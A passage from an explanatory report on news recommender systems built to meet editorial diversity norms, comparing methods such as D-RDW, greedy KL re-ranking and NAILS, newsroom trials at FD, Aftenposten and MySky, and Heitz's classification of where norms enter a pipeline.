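| Neural models alone | 0.874–0.880 | 0.326–0.343 | 0.544–0.645 | 0.610–0.632 |
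| With greedy KL | 0.250 | 0.789 | 0.133 | 0.589–0.612 |
| With PM-2 | 0.250 | 0.789 | 0.150 | 0.576–0.604 |
| With MMR | 0.270 | 0.807 | 0.204–0.226 | 0.598–0.616 |
| D-RDW | 0.250 | 0.789 | 0.133 | 0.394 |
| Random selection | 0.873 | 0.346 | 0.634 | 0.705 |

Greedy KL matched D-RDW on every score for party and sentiment. The averages over 15,339 lists equalled the target to three decimal places, so nearly every list must have met it. This suggests that greedy KL's failure to look ahead did not visibly worsen its results, and that D-RDW rarely had to fall back on filling places with random articles.

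The neural models' party scores are almost the same as those of random selection, so training on clicks did not noticeably worsen the party mix. The mix was already lopsided because most articles mention no party. In this experiment, the target corrected for the newspaper's supply of articles more than for any bias in the algorithm. These models predicted clicks only slightly better than chance, so a stronger click model might have skewed the mix further.

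D-RDW's clear advantage is in fragmentation, which measures how much readers' lists differ in the events they cover and should be low in a deliberative recommender. D-RDW scored 0.394, while every re-ranked list stayed close to 0.6. It even beat PLD, the Zurich algorithm designed to give all readers a shared set of issues, which scored 0.418. D-RDW's target doesn't cover shared events, so the improvement must come from how it finds and selects articles. Random walks probably explain part of it, since RWE-D, which uses them without a party target, scored 0.443. However, RP³β, another random-walk method, scored 0.582, so random walks alone do not guarantee a shared agenda.

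D-RDW also stayed slightly closer to readers' usual topics, with a topic calibration score of 0.407, compared with 0.433 to 0.483 for the re-ranked lists. A list can apparently meet the full political quota and still give readers a familiar mix of topics.

As a side effect, meeting the party target moved the balance of minority and majority voices further from that of the item pool. The score for alternative voices, which measures this distance, rose from about 0.06 for the neural models to between 0.09 and 0.12 for all the re-ranked lists and D-RDW. The score does not show whether minority or majority voices gained.

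Li and colleagues also estimated energy use per user. Building D-RDW's graph took 2.81 watt-seconds, while training the neural models took 327 to 523. Producing a list took D-RDW another 11.76 watt-seconds. A publisher that already runs a neural model has already used the energy to train it, but the re-ranking step alone took 24 to 52 watt-seconds, more than D-RDW needed to build its graph and produce a list. These amounts are small. Even NPA's training comes to about 2.2 kilowatt-hours for all 15,339 users, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour. Speed is the better argument for D-RDW, because a system that needs less computation can update its lists more often as news breaks.

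### Two more datasets

Heitz and colleagues report the same Danish results and add results for MIND, the dataset from MSN News, and NeMig, the German collection on migration. MIND has 48,592 test users and 65,058 articles, while NeMig has 3,242 and 4,933. AUC, the last column below, is the chance that a model scores a clicked article above an unclicked one.

| Dataset and method | Party Gini | Fragmentation | AUC |
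|---|---|---|---|
| MIND: neural models alone | 0.854–0.905 | 0.443–0.712 | 0.593–0.626 |
| MIND: with greedy KL | 0.250 | 0.458–0.692 | Not recomputed |
| MIND: D-RDW | 0.250 | 0.433 | 0.511 |
| NeMig: neural models alone | 0.725–0.808 | 0.730–0.870 | 0.491–0.552 |
| NeMig: with greedy KL | 0.250 | 0.667–0.758 | Not recomputed |
| NeMig: D-RDW | 0.250 | 0.737 | 0.550 |

Greedy KL and D-RDW again met the party target in both datasets, but D-RDW lost much of its lead on other measures. On MIND, its click predictions were barely better than guessing, and its fragmentation score was only slightly below the 0.458 of NPA with greedy KL. A publisher with data like MIND's would do better to re-rank NPA's recommendations. NPA predicted clicks far more accurately (0.595), and its readers had almost as many events in common.

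On NeMig, two of the three neural models had lower fragmentation than D-RDW after greedy KL re-ranking. D-RDW did well on AUC there, but it used longer walks than the other random-walk methods, which scored about 0.45, worse than guessing. Heitz and colleagues attribute the generally poor results of random walks on NeMig to its sparse graph.

On MIND, MMR had no target and gave a party Gini of 0.000 with all three models, which means it selected four articles from each of the five party groups. Sixteen of the 20 articles therefore mentioned a party, while the target called for 12. An editor who had chosen the target would count this as a miss, even though party dissimilarity, the usual measure of diversity, was higher for MMR (0.842) than for the target (0.789).

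NeMig's sentiment target, an even split between positive and negative, shows how much a target can distort coverage. Randomly selected lists had a sentiment Gini of 0.929, which with two groups means that about 96% of the articles had the same tone, presumably negative given the subject. Greedy KL and D-RDW made every list half positive and half negative, so 10 of a reader's 20 articles about migration came from about 4% of the supply. This gives readers a badly misleading idea of how the press covers migration, even if a deliberative editor might want some relief from gloomy news.

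### What the norm costs in accuracy

The accuracy lost by the Zurich re-rankers is unknown because Heitz and colleagues calculated AUC from the models' predictions and, since the values were low anyway, did not recompute it after re-ranking. They still present AUC as evidence that the re-rankers recommend relevant articles, but AUC calculated before re-ranking cannot show this. On EB-NeRD, the neural models had an AUC of 0.549 to 0.564 and D-RDW had a similar AUC of 0.554. D-RDW's figure also comes from its prediction scores, so it does not reflect any articles that the solver promoted to meet the target.

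The re-ranking changed the lists a great deal. In a list of 20 articles that matched the Danish dataset, about 16 would mention no party, but the target allows only eight. At least eight places must therefore go to articles that the click model had ranked lower.

Recomputing the accuracy would not be simple, because the log does not show how the reader would have responded to most of the recommended articles. In a typical EB-NeRD session, the reader saw 11 articles and clicked one, whereas the re-rankers chose from more than 4,400.

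The closest available evidence comes from Steck's test on 140,000 film viewers, which varied the weight λ on the target. Recall is the proportion of films a user went on to play that the list had included:

| Weight on target (λ) | Recall, top 10 | Divergence, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Divergence, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
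| 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.084 | 0.460 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |
| 0.999 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.339 | 0.005 |

Most of the improvement came with little loss of recall. At λ = 0.5, the top ten's recall fell by 5% and its divergence from the target fell by 60%. When almost all the weight was on the target, recall fell by 61%, and the last increase in λ, from 0.99 to 0.999, did not improve the mix further. The trade-off was smaller for longer lists because they had room to meet the target and still include the user's favourites.

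A news target could reduce recall more than this, because Steck's target was the viewer's own taste and an editor's target may be far from it. But recall only counts what people chose at the time. If the football reader never saw the opposition's alternative budget, recommending it counts as an error even if they would have enjoyed it. Steck's figures are therefore more useful as a warning about short lists than as an estimate for news, and an outlet would have to run a live test to learn how much re-ranking worsens its own recommendations.

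### How much the candidate list matters

Li and colleagues argue for building the norm into the model because a re-ranker can only reorder the candidate list, while a model has access to the whole item pool. The argument is sound in principle, but their experiment does not support it, since greedy KL met the target as exactly as D-RDW did.

The size of the candidate lists explains why. The researchers selected articles from the entire test pool of more than 4,400 and mention no shorter cut-off for the re-rankers. A short candidate list would have made the result almost impossible. If 18 articles in the pool mention both government and opposition, and click scores are unrelated to party, a candidate list would need about 1,700 articles for 99% of readers to have the required three.

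D-RDW can choose only from articles that its walks reach. A neural model can score any article with text, so a re-ranker applied to its output may have more candidates than D-RDW does.

Large platforms work with much shorter lists. In the industrial systems that *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes, only a few dozen items reach the diversity step. Given the Danish shares, a list that short would almost never contain the three articles mentioning both government and opposition that the Zurich target requires. Short lists also miss much of what people want. In *Decision4Rec* (2026), a trained recommender's 30 best candidates included the item a user chose next for only 12% to 23% of users.

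Missing candidates limited how well PM-2 worked in Dang and Croft's tests, where it re-ranked the top 50 pages for each search in two sets. In one set, those pages covered 54% of the possible meanings on average, and PM-2 raised a standard diversity score by 17%. In the other, they covered 70% and the score rose by 40%, although that set also had more relevant pages for each meaning. When the candidates covered less than half of the meanings, PM-2 worsened the results for more searches than it improved. It had given places in the ranking to meanings with no relevant pages, so irrelevant pages filled them.

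Longer candidate lists are not always better, however. Dang and Croft also tried the top 100, 500 and 1,000 pages, and all four methods they tested worked best with 50. They do not explain why, but pages further down are usually less relevant, and each one may be mislabelled. A news re-ranker that ignores click scores has the same weakness, because it is as likely to choose the 1,000th candidate as the tenth if both have the required label.

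It makes more sense to choose the extra candidates by label. *Representation Online Matters* (2023) proposes increasing diversity at the retrieval stage, when the system first collects its candidates. One of its three techniques is to fetch more candidates than usual and then re-rank them, which works with any retrieval system but is often impractical. More directly, the news site could add the ten best articles about the opposition to every reader's 50 candidates.

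The site should add these articles without removing any of the original 50. *Decision4Rec* merged a recommender's list with candidates from other sources, giving every source equal weight. The merged lists lost 4% to 29% of the users' next choices that the recommender had found, because candidates from weaker sources replaced some of the recommender's own. Adding to the full list avoids that loss and still gives the re-ranker an opposition article to choose.

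## Pipelines that also optimise engagement

Greedy KL and PM-2 can build a list without using click scores. A publisher that depends on subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep using those scores after the candidate stage. It can add engagement and the normative objective together in one score, maximise engagement under a normative constraint, or apply the two in separate steps.

### Weighted sums and constraints

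A weighted sum has the form

Score = (1 − λ) × engagement + λ × norm

where λ runs from 0 (engagement only) to 1 (norm only). The weight is misleading unless the two scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose the predicted click rates of the candidates range from 2% to 12%, while their norm scores range from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the norm term varies ten times as much as the engagement term, so it decides almost everything. Developers can avoid this by converting both to z-scores, which means subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation.

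Adding a second term to a recommender's score does not by itself make the system normative, because that term may also serve engagement. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) combines relevance with an estimate of how curious an item will make a particular viewer, which serves engagement as much as relevance does. In a live test on a large Asian video platform, the combined score increased clicks, views and viewing time, and the company adopted it.

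A constraint works differently, because the software looks for the most clickable list among those that satisfy the norm. D-RDW does this with walk probability in place of a click score. To see the difference, suppose the news site has three articles for the carbon tax and three against, and wants to show every reader two of each. It could add a fixed bonus to the click score of every article against the tax, but the bonus that produces the right list depends on the reader:

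| Reader | Click rates, articles for the tax | Click rates, articles against | Bonus needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild supporter | 30%, 26%, 22% | 15%, 12%, 10% | 10 to 16 |
| Strong supporter | 30%, 26%, 22% | 5%, 2%, 1% | 20 to 25 |
| Opponent | 15%, 12%, 10% | 30%, 26%, 22% | −16 to −10 |

No single bonus works for all three readers. A 12-point bonus gives the mild supporter the intended list, but the strong supporter gets only one article against the tax and the opponent gets only one in favour. A solver required to choose two articles for the tax and two against gives all three readers the intended list.

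The loss of clicks under the constraint also depends on the reader. The mild supporter's expected clicks fall from 0.93 to 0.83 per list, or 11%, and the strong supporter's fall from 0.83 to 0.63, or 24%. An outlet that finds this loss too large could require only one article from each side. In this example, that rule would give each reader the same list as no constraint at all, because the four articles each reader is most likely to click already include one from the other side.

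### The order of the steps

When a pipeline handles the norm and engagement in separate steps, the later step can undo the earlier one. For example, a normative step might produce a list of 20 articles on the tax, ten for and ten against, but the site's app shows only five. If the next step keeps the five with the most predicted clicks, a strong supporter may see nothing against the tax. Even if a reader's predicted clicks were unrelated to an article's position, the final five would split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance in 30% of cases.

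If the steps are reversed, the click model picks the 20 candidates and the normative step chooses five of them. The reader then gets three articles on one side and two on the other, as long as the candidates include at least two from each side. The site could also keep the original order of steps, have the normative step alternate between the two sides, and cut the list after the fifth article without using click scores again.

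Steps unrelated to clicks can cause the same problem. The news site's rule of one article per topic would delete all but one of the carbon tax articles if it ran after the normative step. Heitz and colleagues built their software so that each stage passes a saved list to the next, and a developer can reload one candidate list to test several re-rankers on it. Saved lists would also help an outlet find which step removed one side.

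### NAILS

In machine learning, *label shift* is a change in how common each class is. For example, a model that learned to diagnose flu in summer will underestimate it in winter. One remedy is to multiply the model's estimates by the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* applies this remedy as if the publisher's target shares were the new shares. Its method, NAILS, adjusts the predictions of an existing click model without retraining it.

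The model supplies p(i|u), the probability that user u will choose article i. Averaging these predictions over all users gives p(c), the current share of each category c, and the editors supply a target share, t(c). NAILS assumes that the new shares would leave the pattern of reading within each category unchanged. If p* stands for the adjusted model, this means

p*(i, u | c) = p(i, u | c) = p(c, i, u) / p(c)

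Multiplying by the target share gives the adjusted joint probability:

p*(c, i, u) = p(c, i, u) × t(c) / p(c)

In practice, each article's probability gets multiplied by its category's weight, which is the target share divided by the current share. The software then divides each user's results by their total so that they add up to 1. (An article that belongs partly to several categories gets a blend of their weights.)

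Suppose the news site wants to move some attention from sport to politics. For the football reader, the calculation is:

| Category | Current share | Target share | Weight | Reader's probability | After NAILS | Halfway (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Politics | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Other news | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

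Multiplying the reader's probabilities by the weights gives 0.3125, 0.35 and 0.30. Dividing each by their sum, 0.9625, gives the "After NAILS" column. The last column is the average of the reader's original and adjusted probabilities. NAILS is a weighted sum of the two, and a publisher can change the weights by changing λ.

Dividing by each user's total is also why NAILS only approximates its target. If the site's one other reader has probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, the adjusted averages for the two are 0.253, 0.350 and 0.397, which are very close to the target. If instead one reader's probabilities are 0.80, 0 and 0.20 and the other's are 0, 0.40 and 0.60, the current shares and the weights stay the same, but the adjusted averages are 0.36, 0.27 and 0.37, which are much further from the target. To hit it exactly, the site would need the first reader, the sports fan, to make up 35%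 of its audience instead of half, and a ranking method cannot change the makeup of the audience.

This is a serious weakness for a viewpoint norm, because the readers furthest from the norm get the least of what it is supposed to provide. Multiplication leaves a probability of zero at zero, and a reader with 99% sport and 1% politics would still have less than 3% politics after the adjustment.

### The test on Danish news

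The researchers, several of whom work for Ekstra Bladet's publisher, tested NAILS on EB-NeRD. This dataset was used in a 2024 competition that Kruse, Polignano and colleagues set up partly to study how well recommenders align with editorial values (*RecSys Challenge 2024*, 2024). The researchers used NRMS to predict clicks and tested two targets. The uniform target gave every category an equal share, and the editorial target copied the category mix of the candidate lists. They reasoned that this mix approximates what editors intend because editors curate the lists.

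They compared NAILS with CaliRec, which is Steck's greedy calibration method with the publisher's target in place of the user's history. A deterministic version of NAILS recommended the ten articles with the highest adjusted probabilities, and a stochastic version drew ten at random according to those probabilities. The table shows the average KL divergence between each user's ten articles and the target, so lower is better:

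| Target and weight on it | CaliRec | NAILS, deterministic | NAILS, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, λ = 0 | 4.872 | 4.872 | 3.889 |
| Uniform, λ = 0.5 | 0.035 | 3.414 | 2.983 |
| Uniform, λ = 0.99 | 0.028 | 4.034 | 2.508 |
| Editorial, λ = 0 | 3.802 | 3.802 | 2.060 |
| Editorial, λ = 0.5 | 0.496 | 3.460 | 2.028 |
| Editorial, λ = 0.99 | 0.571 | 3.464 | 2.031 |

CaliRec came far closer to both targets because it builds each list to reduce the divergence, whereas NAILS adjusts the probabilities that determine the list. Even when those probabilities are close to the target, the list can be far from it. Suppose the football reader has ten articles available in each category, all equally likely within the category. Before the adjustment, the ten most likely articles are all about sport, and with λ = 0.5 they still are. At full strength, politics has the highest probability, so all ten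 are about politics. A similar effect may explain why deterministic NAILS did best on the uniform target at λ = 0.3, with a divergence of 3.160, and then got worse.

NAILS does much better on totals across all users. Its combined recommendations matched the editorial target more closely than CaliRec's did, although CaliRec's remained closer to the uniform target. Totals are the right measure for a publisher that wants every section of the newsroom to get its share of readers. They are a poor guide to viewpoint diversity, because the totals can be balanced while each reader sees only one side.

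The effect on accuracy also depended on the target. Unlike the Zurich comparison, this experiment measured AUC after the adjustment. Under the editorial target, AUC rose for both methods, slightly more for NAILS. Under the uniform target, it generally fell. NRMS may have learned category preferences that did not match the news of the test period, in which case the editorial target would have corrected an error in the model. The rise does not show that normative targets in general can be met without losing accuracy. An editorial target that copies the category mix already in the candidate lists requires little adjustment from readers, whereas the uniform target gives opinion articles, about 3% of the dataset, as much space as entertainment, at 23%.

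The uniform target also reduced the share of the 155 candidate articles that deterministic NAILS recommended to at least one user, from 88% before any adjustment to 74% at λ = 0.99, because the small categories have few articles and everyone got the same ones. Under the editorial target, this coverage rose to about 92%. The stochastic version always covered all the candidates, as expected with random draws over so many users.

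### Frames as a second score

The frame-diversity model from *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* uses MANNeR's weighted sum of content and frame similarity, with both converted to z-scores. A negative λ favours unfamiliar frames. The results show how the balance between accuracy and diversity shifts as λ falls. Frame distance here is RADio's calibration score, applied to frames:

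| λ | AUC, Brazil | Frame distance, Brazil | AUC, Denmark | Frame distance, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.781 | 0.684 | 0.617 | 0.630 |
| 0 | 0.781 | 0.688 | 0.614 | 0.630 |
| −0.4 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.596 | 0.669 |
| −1 | 0.668 | 0.785 | 0.563 | 0.655 |

On the Brazilian data, moving λ from 0 to −0.4 produced about 70% of the available increase in frame distance, with a quarter of the total loss in AUC. On the Danish data, going beyond −0.4 lowered accuracy further and made the lists more similar to readers' histories, so a publisher would have no reason to choose −1 there.

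It matters who sets λ because a small positive value, which favours familiar frames, slightly improved ranking quality in both datasets (top row). A team that tuned λ for accuracy alone would therefore choose a value that works against diversity, and the publisher could still point to the system's "frame component".

Readers' histories limited how many new frames the recommendations could add. At λ = −1, Brazilian readers got an average of 1.8 new frames, and Danish readers got 0.2. The Danish readers' histories already contained an average of 11.8 of the 15 frames, which left few to add, whereas the Brazilian readers' histories contained 3.8.

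As the system avoided familiar frames, its lists also moved further from readers' usual categories in both datasets. Articles about crime, for example, tend to have a crime frame, so avoiding the frame can mean avoiding the topic. Someone who has read about the carbon tax as a question of household budgets might get an article on hospital safety instead of one on how the tax affects poorer regions. The researchers suggest adding a component that keeps the category the same while the frame varies, which a deliberative editor would need.

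### Editorial re-ranking in newsrooms

Offline tests cannot show whether readers will click on articles recommended to meet a norm. An early live test took place at *Het Financieele Dagblad* (FD), a Dutch financial newspaper. Its recommender predicted clicks from about 60 features of articles and readers. FD trained a new model every night on readers' behaviour from the previous week.

*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) first compared the top five recommendations for each of 115 readers with the five articles that editors had highlighted on the front page. The recommendations covered a wider range of sections, with an average pairwise difference of 0.74, against 0.60 for the editors' selection. They covered a narrower range of authors, probably because the model relied heavily on which authors a reader had read before.

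The editors cared about dynamism, or how quickly new articles appear on the page. Lu and colleagues measured it as the share of a list that was not in the previous version. At each editorial update, an average of 32% of the editors' articles were new, compared with 16% of the recommended ones. When every update of the recommended lists was counted, including those between editorial updates, their figure rose to 42%, higher than the editors'.

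The researchers then re-ranked the click model's output to increase dynamism, mainly by giving recent articles more weight, and tested this for ten days on 1,108 readers. Readers who got the re-ranked lists moved to more dynamic articles, and the recommender's accuracy did not change significantly. This is good evidence that a newsroom can build one of its own values into a working system. The evidence is weaker for harder norms, because readers of financial news want fresh articles anyway, while supporters of the carbon tax may not want to read its opponents' arguments.

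The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten instead added personalisation to a front page that editors controlled. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses all three ways of mixing. Editors place the first four articles by hand, along with three or four more further down. They also decide which articles the software may choose from, under rules that guarantee a minimum number of certain types, such as opinion pieces. The software then fills the remaining places, up to 90% of the page, using a weighted sum.

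The old formula gave popularity a weight of 50%, recency 25% and recent click-through rate 25%. The recency score includes a news value that journalists assign when they publish an article, so editorial judgement enters there as well. The new formula reduces these three weights to 40%, 20% and 20% and gives the other 20% to a prediction of the individual reader's interest, based on the behaviour of similar readers. In effect,

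New score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × personal score

with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a report on a new tram line has an old score of 62.5 and a feature on mountain huts has 45. A keen hiker's personal scores for them are 10 and 90. The tram report's new score is 52 and the feature's is 54, so the feature moves ahead. If the feature's old score had been 40, it would have stayed behind. The cap on personalisation lets a reader's tastes overturn close calls while leaving the biggest stories on top.

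Aftenposten tested the new formula on about 58,000 subscribers for 34 days in the winter of 2023–24, with half of them keeping the old one:

| Measure | Old formula | With 20% personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Different articles shown per day, all readers | 142 | 245 |
| Gini coefficient of articles seen, by section | 0.650 | 0.615 |
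| Share of clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

These figures cover only articles that the software placed and that at least one reader clicked. The click-through rate rose almost entirely because readers scrolled past fewer articles, since clicks rose by only about 1%. Holzleitner and colleagues interpret this as readers needing less effort to find something interesting. A participatory editor might be less pleased, because people also learn from headlines they do not click, and readers saw 12% fewer of them.

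The lower Gini coefficient means that exposure was more evenly spread across sections, which Holzleitner and colleagues count as a gain for journalistic values, but the changes in individual sections are more ambiguous. Debate rose from the eighth most displayed section to the sixth, while politics fell from ninth place to outside the top ten and football entered it. Editors may have compensated by placing political stories by hand. The test did not measure viewpoints or how many articles readers had in common. Readers probably had fewer in common, because 245 different articles were in circulation instead of 142.

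Even so, the experiment weakens the assumption that engagement always conflicts with editorial goals. The old formula gave half its weight to popularity, so it kept showing everyone the same few stories, and a modest amount of personalisation countered that. Aftenposten kept the new formula after the test.

### MySky

MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky, lets users see and change how it balances engagement against other goals. Social media platforms rarely show users this balance. Researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University run the project, which had more than 60,000 daily users by August 2026 (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*).

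The feed follows the usual stages, first collecting posts from four sources. A screenshot in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows one possible mix: 30% from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. The software then scores every post for engagement and constructiveness, weighted equally by default. Finally, it penalises repeated authors and topics.

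The normative part is a constructiveness score. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that it rewards reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and penalises generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. The score builds on text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Angry posts can still count as constructive if they help people relate to one another across a disagreement.

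A pipeline might rank two posts about the carbon tax by a weighted average of their engagement and constructiveness, each scored from 0 to 1. An insult aimed at the finance minister scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a bus driver's account of rising fuel bills scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the totals are 0.50 and 0.55, so the bus driver's post ranks first. If a user raises the weight on engagement to 75%, the totals become 0.65 and 0.475, and the insult ranks first.

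Because users control the sliders, the norm applies only as long as they want it to. This fits Helberger's liberal model, in which people choose their own settings, and it avoids the objection that a platform is imposing its values. It would not satisfy a participatory or deliberative editor, since the people who most enjoy insults can remove the insult penalty. DiResta and Kramer acknowledge the power of default settings, which may matter more than the sliders if most people never adjust anything.

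Constructiveness is also different from viewpoint diversity. A feed made up entirely of thoughtful posts in favour of the tax could score very well. Two of the four sources depend on whom the user follows, and a third on what the user has liked, so opposing posts may seldom reach the scoring stage. The later penalty for repeated topics could remove a good reply from the other side because the feed already has a post about the tax. Tech and Social Cohesion describe a longer-term plan to identify where a community disagrees and look for posts that people on both sides respond to well.

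### Compared with re-ranking by norms alone

A mixed pipeline can give editors as much control as a norm-only re-ranker if it treats the norm as a constraint and no later step violates it. With a weighted sum, editors control the weight λ, but the mix also depends on the click model. If engineers retrain the model and its predictions become more extreme, the same λ will produce less diverse lists. Editors who use a weighted sum should therefore set a target for the finished list and adjust λ until the lists meet it.

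Maximising expected clicks subject to a normative target yields at least as many predicted clicks as re-ranking on the norm alone, which may pick any list that meets the target. The CaliRec results suggest that including clicks need not weaken the norm much. At λ = 0.5, the divergence from the uniform target was 0.035, compared with 0.028 when the norm had 99% of the weight. Clicks had less than half the influence at λ = 0.5, however, because the probabilities of 155 candidates are tiny next to a divergence of several units. The better argument for leaving clicks out is that ranking by them can fill the opposition's place with a column ridiculing it, as in the D-RDW example.

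Mixed systems have a stronger commercial record than norm-only ones. FD and Aftenposten both tested theirs on paying customers or logged-in readers without losing accuracy or clicks, while the Zurich comparison of norm-only re-rankers used past data. Northwestern IPR, a policy research institute, reports that in an experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, redesigned feeds could reduce toxic content while preserving the overall experience. Large platforms also face an internal obstacle, since employees' performance metrics and incentives often depend strongly on engagement, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. In such a company, the normative weight λ is easy to erode because each team that wants better figures can lower it slightly and show that clicks went up, whereas a constraint is harder to weaken without anyone noticing.

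Norm-only re-ranking is the easiest to audit. Li and colleagues describe sampling to a target distribution as easily explainable, and an outsider with the labels and the finished lists can check it by counting. Counting also works for a mixed pipeline with a constraint. For a weighted sum, the count shows what readers received but not why, so an auditor also needs the weights and the scores of the articles that were left out. MySky supplies much of this, and its code is open source. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a panel that shows where each post came from and how each component affected its position. Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, invites other platforms to copy the system. Auditing NAILS requires records of everyone's recommendations, because its totals can match the target while most individual lists miss it.

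## How these systems are classified

A publisher that calls its news app "norm-aware" could mean that the norm shapes the data its model learns from, the model itself, the final choice of articles, or only a diversity report that the editors read once a month. In 2023, Heitz proposed labels that separate these cases, partly because many people who study such systems come from law or political science and do not read code. Other researchers group the systems by the theory of democracy they follow or by where their content comes from.

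### Heitz's classes

Heitz starts from research on fairness in machine learning, where developers remove an unwanted bias from the data, the model or its output. Heitz treats a norm as a wanted bias that developers can add at the same three stages, and counts evaluation as a fourth. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had already listed these four stages for diversity in general in 2022, and Heitz turned them into labels with subclasses and ratings.

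In the definitions, N is the set of normative objectives, f is the objective the model optimises, T is the set of objectives of the re-ranking steps, r is any objective in T, and m is a metric that scores the finished lists. The sign ∈ means "belongs to", ∉ means "does not belong to" and ∅ is the empty set.

| Class | Where the norm enters | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the data | – |
| 1.1 | The model, with no re-ranking | f ∈ N; T = ∅ |
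| 1.2 | The model and every re-ranking step | f ∈ N; r ∈ N for every r in T |
| 1.3 | The model and some re-ranking steps, but not all | f ∈ N; r₁ ∈ N and r₂ ∉ N for some r₁ and r₂ in T |
| 2.1 | Every re-ranking step, but not the model | f ∉ N; r ∈ N for every r in T |
| 2.2 | Some re-ranking steps, but not all, and not the model | f ∉ N; r₁ ∈ N and r₂ ∉ N for some r₁ and r₂ in T |
| 3 | Only the evaluation | f ∉ N; r ∉ N for every r in T; m ∈ N |

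The formulas for Classes 1.2 and 2.1 must also require that T is not empty. Without this condition, a plain click model with no re-ranking would qualify as Class 2.1, because in logic any claim about every member of an empty set is true. Heitz's verbal descriptions clearly exclude such a model from that class.

Heitz starts by assuming that a system has no normative features, then checks its dataset, model, re-ranking steps and metrics, in that order. A system with a normative model is Class 1, regardless of the other stages. A system without one is Class 2 if it has a normative re-ranking step. If it has neither, it is Class 3 if it has a normative metric, and Class 0 if only its data is normative.

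If the invented news site balances its training data between articles for and against the carbon tax and changes nothing else, it has a Class 0 system. Adding greedy KL to re-rank the output makes the system Class 2.1. If the site then replaces the click model with one that optimises a norm, the system becomes Class 1.2.

### Ratings of the classes

Heitz also rates each class to help developers choose between them:

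| Class | Normative power | Ease of implementation | Structural limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | Medium to difficult | Depends on data gathered outside the system |
| 1 | High | Difficult | Needs full access to the system |
| 2 | Low | Medium | Needs a large enough pool of candidates |
| 3 | None | Easy | Can only evaluate |

Normative power is the extent to which a class can change what users see. Heitz considers it fixed for each class, unlike implementation difficulty, which a developer can overcome with more money or staff.

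The ratings for ease are consistent with the tools developers have built. In 2025, Heitz and colleagues compared 11 other open-source toolkits for recommender research. Six included metrics for goals beyond accuracy, but none included a normative model.

Heitz's claim that Class 0 has high normative power is more doubtful. It rests on the idea that data can influence the whole system. This is true of the item pool, because a publisher that commissions more articles by the tax's opponents gives every later step more of them to choose from. But balancing the training log does not guarantee balanced lists. Heitz also counts a dataset as normative if it has a diverse selection of topics, and cites MIND, the MSN News data, as an example. By that standard, an ordinary click model at a newspaper with broad coverage could count as a Class 0 system with high normative power.

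Heitz adds rules about which systems researchers can fairly compare. Classes 0, 1 and 2 can share a benchmark, but Class 3 systems can be compared only with one another, on the same metric. The Zurich team, including Heitz, did not follow this rule in 2025. Their tables compare plain neural models, which are Class 3 once scored with RADio, with D-RDW and the re-rankers. The comparison was still useful because it showed how far the click models were from the party target before any normative adjustment.

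### Labelling four systems

Any click model is in Class 3 once a researcher measures its diversity, for example with RADio, even if the operator doesn't know. The label therefore describes the evaluation more than the system. Random selection, one of the six methods that Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested, is in Class 3 for the same reason.

The neural model NRMS with greedy KL is the clearest case. NRMS predicts clicks, and the only re-ranking step follows a norm, so the system is Class 2.1. If the publisher's app then cut the list to the five articles with the most predicted clicks, the system would be Class 2.2.

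D-RDW is much harder to label. Random walks over clicks find the articles, a solver enforces the target, and the software can then sort the list by walk probability and space out articles from the same category. The label depends on where the model ends:

| Part that counts as the model | Steps that count as re-ranking | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Walks, solver and sorting | None | 1.1 |
| Walks and solver | Sorting by walk probability | Class 1, but no subclass fits |
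| Walks and solver | Sorting, plus category spacing as a normative step | 1.3 |
| Walks | Solver | 2.1 |
| Walks | Solver, then sorting by walk probability | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues prefer Class 1 for D-RDW, since they present it as a way to optimise diversity "at the model stage", but they also call it a "re-ranking technique". In their overview, the solver produces the candidate list, while in their pseudocode the candidates are the solver's input. They also supply the solver separately as a re-ranker for neural models such as NRMS. The same solver could therefore have high power inside D-RDW and low power after NRMS, although it enforces the same target in both.

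NAILS could be placed in Class 1 or Class 2, depending on how it is implemented. It multiplies a click model's probabilities by a weight for each category, which seems to fit Class 2. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* describes a simple implementation that adds the logarithm of each weight to the model's log probabilities and passes the result through a softmax layer, a standard last layer that turns a neural network's scores into probabilities. If a developer built this into the model, readers would get exactly the same recommendations, but someone who inspected the code could reasonably choose Class 1.

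### Gaps in the scheme

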